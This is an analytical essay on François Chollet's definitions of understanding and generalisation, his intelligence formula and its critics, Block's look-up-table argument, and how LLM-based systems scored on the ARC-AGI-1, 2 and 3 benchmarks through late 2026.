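Performance on new tasks might show how much a model has learned, even if the training objective cannot. That depends on what counts as new, a problem François Chollet had worked on for years before his post of December 2023. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence rather than understanding, but the post makes the same distinction between memorised skill and broad generalisation. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, connects the two terms by using "understanding", which he borrows from Descartes, to mean the ability to extract reusable abstractions from experience and apply them to new situations.

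In 2019, Chollet objected that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks. He argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general abilities. A chess program may play just as well because its programmers used their own general abilities to build it, so its skill doesn't show that the program has such abilities.

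### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet grades systems by how far they can generalise beyond situations already met. Some do not generalise at all, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, because no position can be new to the program or its programmer. He puts a sorting program that has been proved correct in the same class, although it can sort lists that nobody has sorted before.

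Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on examples that cover the distribution densely. For example, an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally if it can sort new ones.

Broad generalisation, which the 2023 post made the test of understanding, also requires a system to handle unforeseen situations without further human help. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. In 2019 he wrote that arguably no AI system had reached this level.

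Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples are humans and possibly some other species. The textbook illustrates the idea with a Moon landing, where people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts, whereas a neural network that learned from launches alone would need thousands or millions of them.

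A task can be new to a system without being new to the person who built it. In the 1960s Evans, an AI researcher, wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that kind and had written the method into the program. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations the system has not met "system-centric" generalisation. "Developer-aware" generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Chollet wants tests to measure this second kind, and he designed his ARC puzzles to do so. Humans also generalise in this stricter sense, with evolution in the developer's place, because they cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced.

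### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In his terms, a procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. He scores the learner by how efficiently it turns information into skill.

The formula relies on algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read r. Programs are strings too, so this measures how much one program helps in writing another. For a given task, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, R the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, and M₀ the learning system before training.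 The formula combines three quantities:

- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is H(S | R, M₀) / H(S), the fraction of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had R and M₀.
- Priors (P) are [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S), the fraction of the solution that the system contains at the start.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that each step of training offers and the system does not yet have, added up over all steps and divided by H(S).

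The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\operatorname{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where θ is the required skill on task T and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C runs over the possible courses of training after which the system reaches that skill, and p is the probability of each. A system that gets there only half the time therefore earns only half the credit.

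In a toy case with invented numbers, two systems always reach the same skill on one task, and we set ω and θ to 1.

| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 |

System B learns inefficiently. Its priors already covered 0.2 of the solution, so at most 0.8 was left to learn. A total of 1.0 means that it had to be given some information again during training because it had not absorbed it the first time. If a developer builds the whole solution into a system before training, the difficulty and the score both fall to zero, however well the system performs.

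Chollet uses a small example to argue that finding the simplest rule for past data is not enough. Suppose −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true", the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. This complicates the argument from compression, which says that the most compact account of the data captures the process behind them. But Chollet picked the third point to defeat the rule, and with only two examples almost any rule can fail. The problem shrinks as the data grow, and LLMs are trained on a great deal of data.

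Nobody can put actual values into the formula, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity for every string. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) points out that no program can even approximate it to within a fixed margin. The values also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters each complexity by at most a fixed amount. This is often harmless, but Chollet divides one complexity by another, and the change can alter the ratio a lot. In Gurevich's example, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in a language that adds a million to every complexity. If the solution in the toy case is 100 bits long, the same change raises System A's score from 1.5 to about 25,000 and System B's from 0.5 to about 8,300. System A still scores three times as high as System B, but only because this change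 adds the same amount to every complexity, which other changes of language may not do.

Gurevich does not think Chollet's approach depends on the formalism. Chollet presents the definition as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid.

Even if someone could compute the formula, it would not measure understanding. Both systems in the toy case end up able to do the same things, although System B needed five times as much experience. A student who needs five times as many lessons to master calculus may understand it just as well. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant raised a related doubt by asking what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. The first objection does not apply to the 2023 post, which makes understanding depend on how broadly a system generalises, regardless of how much experience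 it needed.

### LLMs as stores of programs

In October 2023 Chollet compared an LLM to a database of millions of "vector programs" and a prompt to a search query, in a passage that Willison quoted. A vector is a list of numbers that gives the coordinates of a point. Language models represent tokens as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, with tokens of related meaning close together. In Word2vec, an older and simpler system, adding a particular vector to a word's point makes the word plural, and adding another turns a male word into a female one. LLMs learn far more complicated transformations of this kind, which Chollet calls vector programs, such as one that turns a paragraph into verse.

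Because the transformations are continuous, a model can interpolate between them. Chollet told Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast in June 2024 that an LLM that can write like a pirate and like Shakespeare can also write like a Shakespearean pirate. Interpolation doesn't work for ordinary computer code, because there is usually no meaningful halfway point between two programs.

Chollet held that such a store gives only local generalisation. Training fits each program to examples, so the program works near those examples and becomes unreliable further away. Smooth functions are also good at recognising patterns but bad at exact step-by-step rules, such as carrying a digit, and the textbook puts LLMs' accuracy at adding numbers without a code tool at about 70 per cent. Training ends before anyone uses the model, and on his account the model can then fetch a program or blend several, but cannot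 build a new one for a task unlike any it has met. Chollet argued that a model given a few examples in the prompt fetches a stored set of rules that fits them, and that people often mistake this for learning a new task.

The claim about exact rules is too strong for neural networks in general. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a network learned modular addition, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the training examples. With more training it learned a general algorithm, then removed the parts that had stored the answers. So gradual adjustment of a smooth function can produce a general method. By Chollet's definitions this is still local generalisation, because the new sums belong to the same task as the old ones. But the experiment shows that a system that generalises only locally can still do more than fill in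 between remembered cases.

Chollet soon exempted some systems from his verdict. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did far better on the ARC puzzles than earlier models, and he wrote that it adapted to new tasks in a way the GPT models never had. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, written out in words, to assemble a new program for each puzzle as it works. Willison, who reported this, was no longer sure that o3 qualified as an LLM, because it did more than "just next-token prediction". A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) narrowed his criticism to large-scale pretraining, which he said had "plateaued on true generalization". His verdict that LLMs generalise only locally is therefore best read as a claim about pretrained models that answer directly, without searching through chains of reasoning.

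### A difference in kind or in degree

In a widely shared 2024 text on reasoning, Chollet distinguished two ways to solve an equation such as ax + b = c. One is to recall the method learned at school. The other is to work out a method from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, without having been taught it. He compared the first to a studious pupil who cannot deviate from what they have memorised, and the second to a smart pupil who pays no attention in class and passes by improvising. He thought LLMs on their own could only solve problems the first way.

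Someone who reposted the text doubted that the two pupils must be doing different kinds of thing, and suggested that GPT-4 might be the mediocre child and GPT-6, which did not yet exist, the smart one. On this view, the pupil who improvises has also memorised methods, but they are smaller and more general, and the pupil combines them more fluently. The LessWrong essay *what if llms are mostly crystallized intelligence* also describes continuity between crystallised intelligence (knowledge and skills already learned) and fluid intelligence (the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems). It adds, however, that LLMs have much less fluid intelligence than humans with comparable skills.

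Chollet's formula supports the objection, because difficulty, priors and experience are all matters of degree. He told Carroll that LLMs have "non-zero intelligence", though an extremely low amount. But he thinks the mechanisms differ in kind, since fetching a stored program is a different operation from building a new one. His main evidence is that making pretrained models about 50,000 times larger hardly improved their results on ARC, whereas letting models search during the test did improve them. This supports his view that search matters, but it is weaker evidence for two different kinds of mind, because the search draws on what the same sort of pretrained network has learned, and more time and working space may be enough for such a network to start improvising.

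### Where local generalisation ends

We can easily tell which inputs count as local for a classifier of cats and dogs. This is harder for an LLM, which has trained on law, cookery, chess commentary, physics and a huge amount of software. The more its training covers, the more tasks fall inside the known distribution. A model that generalised only locally could therefore still do most of what people ask of it. Chollet accepts this, and said in February 2024 that a system can be useful across a set of known, fixed scenarios without intelligence.

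Outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Chollet told Carroll that LLMs appear creative only because no person has seen everything they trained on. That may be true of many answers, but if it is used to explain every success, no result could count against his account, because any task a model fails can be called new and any task it solves can be called familiar. To test the account, researchers need a measure of familiarity that does not depend on the model's score. The textbook specifically predicts that success depends entirely on familiarity and not at all on complexity. If that is right, a model that solves hard problems of familiar types should fail very simple problems of an unfamiliar type.

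Interpolation is also less restrictive than it sounds. Carroll gave the example of a Shakespearean sonnet that explains spontaneous symmetry breaking, an idea from particle physics. Perhaps nobody has written one, but Chollet agreed that a model could produce it by interpolating. He means interpolation in the model's internal space, whose layout is determined by training. Two situations that look unrelated may be close together in that space if the model represents an abstract feature they share. So saying that a model "only interpolates" sets no definite limit on what it can do unless we also specify which points are close together in its space.

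Chollet believes that everything people encounter recombines a fairly small number of basic elements, so they never deal with complete novelty either. He calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis, and on this view intelligence consists in extracting those elements and recombining them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that empiricist philosophers in the tradition of Hume have long defended the idea that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity. Chollet disagrees with them mostly about what "flexible" means. He says that LLMs can blend programs but are bad at chaining them so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Whether a model can chain programs is easier to check than whether it interpolates.

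### Block's look-up table

Chollet said his distinction was one of behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that behaves perfectly in a Turing test but seems to understand nothing. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who consider the enormous but finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. They list all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It always has a sensible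 answer, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The machine could hardly exist, since by Block's rough estimate its list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that logical possibility is enough, because his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence. One response is to require that a system work without such a huge store. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure on which a table with m answers of b bits each scores log₂m / (mb), so a million answers of 100 bits each would score about 0.0000002. Block had already answered this sort of proposal by arguing that anyone who adds a condition on how a system reaches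 its answers has accepted that behaviour alone does not determine whether it is intelligent.

An LLM is too small to be a look-up table of every possible conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* calculates that a table for every 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had 340 billion parameters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that look-up tables are unproductive, quoting the remark that they "only give back what has been already put in". A partial table is a more realistic worry, and Block himself suggested a hybrid machine with a small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. Millière and Buckner note that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn, and they treat Block's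 machine as the hypothesis that evidence about LLMs has to defeat. In the second part of their survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they conclude, with some qualifications, that it does.

Under developer-aware novelty, Block's machine correctly counts as not generalising at all, because its programmers foresaw every conversation and nothing the judge types is new to them. It scores zero in the formula because it contains the whole solution from the start. Chollet told Carroll that the only intelligence in a hand-written program is the programmer's. Block makes much the same point with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play belongs to his opponents.

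This answer means that Chollet's criterion is not purely behavioural. No conversation within the hour could expose the machine, because the table covers them all. To judge it correctly, we have to know how it was built or what it contained at the start. Two systems could give identical answers to every question and still differ in intelligence by his definition. In practice, testers also rely on a system's history when they write new tasks and keep them secret from developers.

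Chollet's verbal definition and his formula can give different results for a table that arose by chance. Block notes that the strings could logically exist without any programmers. Nobody would then have foreseen any of the conversations, so under the verbal definition we might have to credit the table with generalising. The formula still gives zero because the table contains all the answers, wherever they came from. The formula's result is better, but it depends on what is inside the system.

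Some philosophers reject Block's verdict on the machine or his explanation of it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, supposes that cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could turn that program into a table that gives the same replies, with the same pauses over hard sums. McDermott argues that if we attribute mental states to the original program, we should attribute them to the table too. This makes the toaster comparison less obviously right, although the intelligence might still belong to the original program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If so, Chollet could keep a behavioural criterion, provided his test counts the relevant behaviour.

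### Building one's own mental models

On 30 October 2025 Willison posted another remark by Chollet, that to really understand a concept "you have to 'invent' it yourself". Chollet wrote that understanding comes from "creating and debugging your own mental models", never from passively taking in content. Willison filed the remark under teaching, not AI, and it reads like advice to learners. As a general account of understanding, however, it conflicts with the 2023 post, which dismissed the question of internal world models as too lofty.

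He had already expressed this idea in the Mindscape interview, where he said that a person who hears a question builds a model of the situation and may run a simulation in it, whereas an LLM fetches a program. He accepted that LLMs have a model of "semantic space", which partly overlaps with a person's model of the world. But he thought it generalised less well than a symbolic model, because it covers only particular situations and those in between, while a symbolic model contains the rules that generate the situations and so also applies to ones nobody has imagined.

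These statements are compatible if understanding is broad generalisation and mental models are how people achieve it. Similarly, a doctor can define a fever by temperature and explain it by an infection. On this reading, the internal question matters a great deal to engineers who want to build systems that understand, but people can judge whether a given system understands without answering it.

The 2025 remark goes further, because it requires a system to build the mental model itself in order to understand. Suppose a system copes with every unforeseen task in a broad domain, and researchers then find either that it contains nothing like a mental model or that its developers copied a finished one into it. The 2023 post implies that the system understands in the first case, and that it might in the second if the tasks really were new to the developers. The 2025 remark implies that it understands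 in neither. Chollet could reply that the first case will never arise because nothing generalises broadly without such models. That would be an empirical claim about mechanisms, which researchers could check only by looking inside systems that pass the behavioural test.

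## Tests on tasks made to be new: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's 2019 paper contained a definition and a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, which is a collection of small visual puzzles. He gave each puzzle its own rule so that solving some would not supply the answers to the rest. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs this test and two successors. LLMs solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and the best models now solve nearly all of them.

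### How an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle works

Each puzzle is made of grids of coloured squares, with ten possible colours and at most 30 squares on a side. The solver sees a few worked pairs, each with an input grid and the correct output grid, but no text explaining the rule. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the correct output grid.

Consider an invented example with a more obvious rule than most real puzzles have. The first input has a blue shape of six squares on the left and a green shape of three squares on the right. In the output, the blue shape has turned red. The rule might be that blue shapes turn red, that the shape on the left turns red, or that the largest shape turns red. In the second pair, a small blue shape is on the left, a large yellow one is on the right, and the yellow one turns red. Only the rule about size fits both pairs. If the test input has a large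 grey shape among four small ones, the solver should copy the grid with the grey shape in red. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one square is wrong.

Chollet meant the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", which children have by age four or five. It includes what makes something an object, how to count, and simple geometry and symmetry. Knowing a lot of history or chemistry should not help.

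Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. In June 2024 Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, suggested that people would struggle with that format too. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write as sequences. He added that an LLM trained on some of the puzzles does fine on small variations of them, so it can read the grids. In his view, it fails when a puzzle uses a rule it has not met.

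The test works only if models haven't seen the answers. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles, half of them for training, and kept others back. ARC Prize runs competition entries offline on a private set so that the puzzles can't leak. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so ARC Prize tests them on a separate "semi-private" set, which it hasn't published but has to send to those servers.

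Human results depend on who takes the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* collects several figures for ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. In an independent study, 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76 per cent on the training puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and 99 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85 per cent. Given these figures, "human level" on this test could mean anything from 64 per cent to nearly 100.

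### From Chollet's forecast to o3

Patel asked Chollet why the biggest LLM of the following year would not master the test. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80 per cent in a year. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data.

At that time GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model, scored about 5 per cent. A team led by Jack Cole had built a far smaller language model that scored about 35 per cent. They had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, and then briefly on the worked pairs of each test puzzle. According to Chollet, it would have scored only 1 or 2 per cent without this brief training. He thought the training on generated puzzles made the model a poor comparison with a child who has never seen such a puzzle, but the brief training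 impressed him because the model was learning during the test.

Within a week of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a score of about 50 per cent on public puzzles using GPT-4o. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he described how the model wrote about 5,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. His software ran them on the worked pairs, showed the model the output of the twelve most promising programs, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. Programs that reproduced the worked pairs supplied the final answers. When ARC Prize ran a version on the semi-private set, it scored 43 per cent.

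The model was unchanged, so it must already have been able to propose correct rules for many puzzles that it got wrong when answering directly. But it proposed them rarely, and an ordinary program Greenblatt wrote picked out the good ones. Chollet had told Patel a few days earlier that program search was working better on ARC than LLMs alone, so the result was consistent with both his account and his critics'.

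Six months later, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of a new reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7 per cent on the semi-private set, within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 a puzzle, while paying a person would cost roughly $5. At the same rate, the more expensive setting would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, and ARC Prize later raised its estimates considerably.

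On the plainest reading, Chollet's forecast had failed in half the time he allowed. He could reply that o3 was not the kind of system he had been asked about, since he thought it searched through chains of reasoning as it worked. He had praised search and learning during the test before o3 existed, so he would not be inventing this distinction after the fact. But the distinction makes his original forecast less informative, because OpenAI built o3 on an LLM and most people would call it one.

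Chollet accepted that o3 adapted to new tasks but denied that it was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can). He pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and expected it to score under 30 per cent on the next version of the test. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, a different model from the preview, scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

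In a June 2025 talk at Y Combinator's start-up school, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as a binary test, in which a system with no fluid intelligence scores near zero and a system with some of it quickly scores high. On this view, a high score shows that the ability is present but gives little indication of how much of it there is. Systems' costs therefore became more interesting to compare than their scores. In December 2025 ARC Prize measured a score of 90.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, a small fraction of what o3 had cost for a slightly lower score.

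### ARC-AGI-2

Brute-force search could solve many of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a weakness unrelated to LLMs that made the benchmark a poor measure of adaptation. In its first public contest, in 2020, the entries could together solve about half of the private puzzles, and most entries were programs that tried huge numbers of simple grid operations.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but a typical puzzle requires the solver to combine several rules, apply them one after another, or infer what symbols mean. For example, small marks in a corner of the grid might determine which shapes to move and which to recolour. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles. They took an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

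ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 because it kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer. Nine or ten people tried each puzzle, so a puzzle that most of them failed could still be included. The average participant solved about 60 per cent.

LLMs that answered directly scored roughly zero at the launch, and reasoning models scored in single figures. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation's 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams and that the winner scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. Entrants had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, which excluded the biggest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent in the 2026 competition and that the winner reached 91.25 per cent. Commercial models had reached similar scores earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep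 Think at 84.6 per cent in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation announced on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid and can take certain actions, but gets no explanation of what they do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the mechanics, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and what a player learns in one helps in the next.

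The score depends on both whether a player succeeds and how many actions it needs. Under the rules at launch, the baseline for a level was the number of actions taken by the second-best first-time human player. The testers divide this number by the player's count and square the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it earns (20/40)², or 25 per cent, for that level. The rule heavily penalises blind trial and error. It also makes low scores look worse than they are, since a person who finished every level with 1.44 times the baseline number of actions would score only 48 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored this much, although people can solve every game.

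In the spring of 2026, the best models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Staff read 160 records of the two models' games, including the models' reasoning. In one common failure, which they called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. Models also dropped correct hypotheses or held on to wrong ones.

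Some of this was due to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score on these games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

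Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and makes them available to all its customers. He said that comparisons between companies become harder, but that this is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent under the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent under a "provider adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning between moves, for about $19,000. More thinking per move often made the test cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer moves. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. As it played, it wrote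 down the mechanics as logical rules and planned using a shorthand it had invented for the state of the game.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives results for two leading models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and two models that did well only on the static puzzles. The figures for the standard harness come from Faisal, and all the others come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model, with date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, score on results page |
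|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | 96.5% | 81.7% | – | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | 94.5% | 78.1% | – | 5.8% |

All five models score far above the average human participant on ARC-AGI-2, but only three play the games well. Inkling 2 Small scores just 2.6 per cent on games that untrained people can learn, which suggests that a high ARC-AGI-2 score does not show a general ability to cope with new tasks. A poorly suited harness might explain part of the gap, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model still scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games once it could retain its reasoning.

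### Broad generalisation or preparation

Chollet's criterion requires a system to cope with situations that neither it nor its developers foresaw. Companies have had the published ARC puzzles for years, and o3's developers trained it on the public training set. This was legitimate, since Chollet published that set to teach the format, but the test is less novel for someone who has practised hundreds of these puzzles than for someone who has never seen one.

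There is direct evidence that at least one later model was trained on a good deal of such data. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that when Google's Gemini 3 was given only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, its reasoning used the benchmark's own colour for each digit. Its training must therefore have covered the format and the kinds of rules that designers of such puzzles like to use. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles or their answers, and knowing that 3 stands for green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. The foundation also concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of current models still depended on what their training covered.

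Small systems show how much preparation alone can achieve. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is tiny by LLM standards, and nobody would expect it to do anything except ARC puzzles. By Chollet's definitions it generalises locally, so local generalisation is enough to solve at least a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it was tested on.

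Heavy search is a weaker objection. Chollet's formula counts built-in knowledge and experience, but not computation. A system that works out a new rule from three examples therefore still gets credit for it, even if it relies on brute force, as Greenblatt's 8,000 programs and o3's enormous bill suggest. The cost of a given score on ARC-AGI-1 has also fallen steeply since o3, so whatever models now do requires far less search. Cost still matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does.

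The argument over scaffolding has mostly concerned Astra. Constantin (2026) takes one side in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter did raise Astra's score from 62.7 per cent to nearly 100. But it cannot explain the rise under the standard harness alone, where scores on the semi-private games went from 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7 per cent with Astra in September. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as human players do. A person who forgot every plan after each move would probably score badly too, and we would not conclude that they were incapable of understanding the game.

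Scaffolding built specially for the test is more of a problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an openly available LLM on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they can consult after their working memory has filled up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so each game's rules were new to it. But Frieder knew the games would have hidden rules and designed the agents' working method to discover them. In one version, Frieder had also trained the model on records of earlier play. The system deserves credit for working out a particular game, but it did so with an approach that came largely from Frieder.

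The strongest evidence for broad generalisation would be success on a new kind of task before anyone had prepared for it. LLMs have a poor record on this, scoring close to zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. High scores followed after about four and a half years, about eleven months and a little over five months, respectively. Untrained people managed all three formats without such a delay. However, ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so the low first scores partly reflect this choice. To judge how well LLMs handle new tasks in general, we would also need to know about the new formats it tried and discarded because models could already do them.

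Other games provide a partial check. OpenAI points out that in the same month GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, it also beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel to a popular one with years of published strategy guides, so the task was less new than its release date suggests. DiG-bench (2026) tests this ability more systematically, with 70 games whose rules the models must discover.

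Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, was impressed by Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says it is "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI system build explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had campaigned for for nearly a decade. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that its test has limits, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

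Astra faced games whose rules it had to discover, and on most levels it learned them in fewer actions than people did. This makes it very hard to defend the claim that LLM-based systems can only retrieve stored solutions. It looks like the adaptation on the fly that Chollet asked for in 2024. But his definition of broad generalisation also requires a wide category of tasks, and grid games with hidden rules are a narrow one that developers had months to study. The results are best described as real adaptation to new tasks within a familiar genre. That is more than local generalisation as Chollet defined it, but less than broad generalisation, such as a car that can drive anywhere.

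### Whether harder versions move the goal

Every time models have mastered a version of the test, ARC Prize has had a harder one ready or in preparation. People who think that LLMs understand may see this as changing the rules whenever models are about to win.

When o3 passed the first version, Chollet answered that the goal was never a particular score. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it has become impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each version measures the remaining gap between people and AI on such tasks, so a new one is needed once models have mastered the old one. The timing supports him to some extent. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the games would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this when Astra mastered them. People who are moving a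 goal also seldom concede anything, and Chollet has conceded something after each success.

His answer works for AGI but less well for understanding. By his own criterion, understanding comes in degrees, so a model that passes ARC-AGI-1 and fails ARC-AGI-3 has some of it. People who treat the latest failure as proof that it had none are moving the goalposts, whatever the designers intended. The method is also one-sided, because the designers choose only tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Many tasks are now the opposite, and people would score as poor generalisers on a test built from those. The series can therefore help locate what machines still lack, but it cannot measure how much they understand overall.

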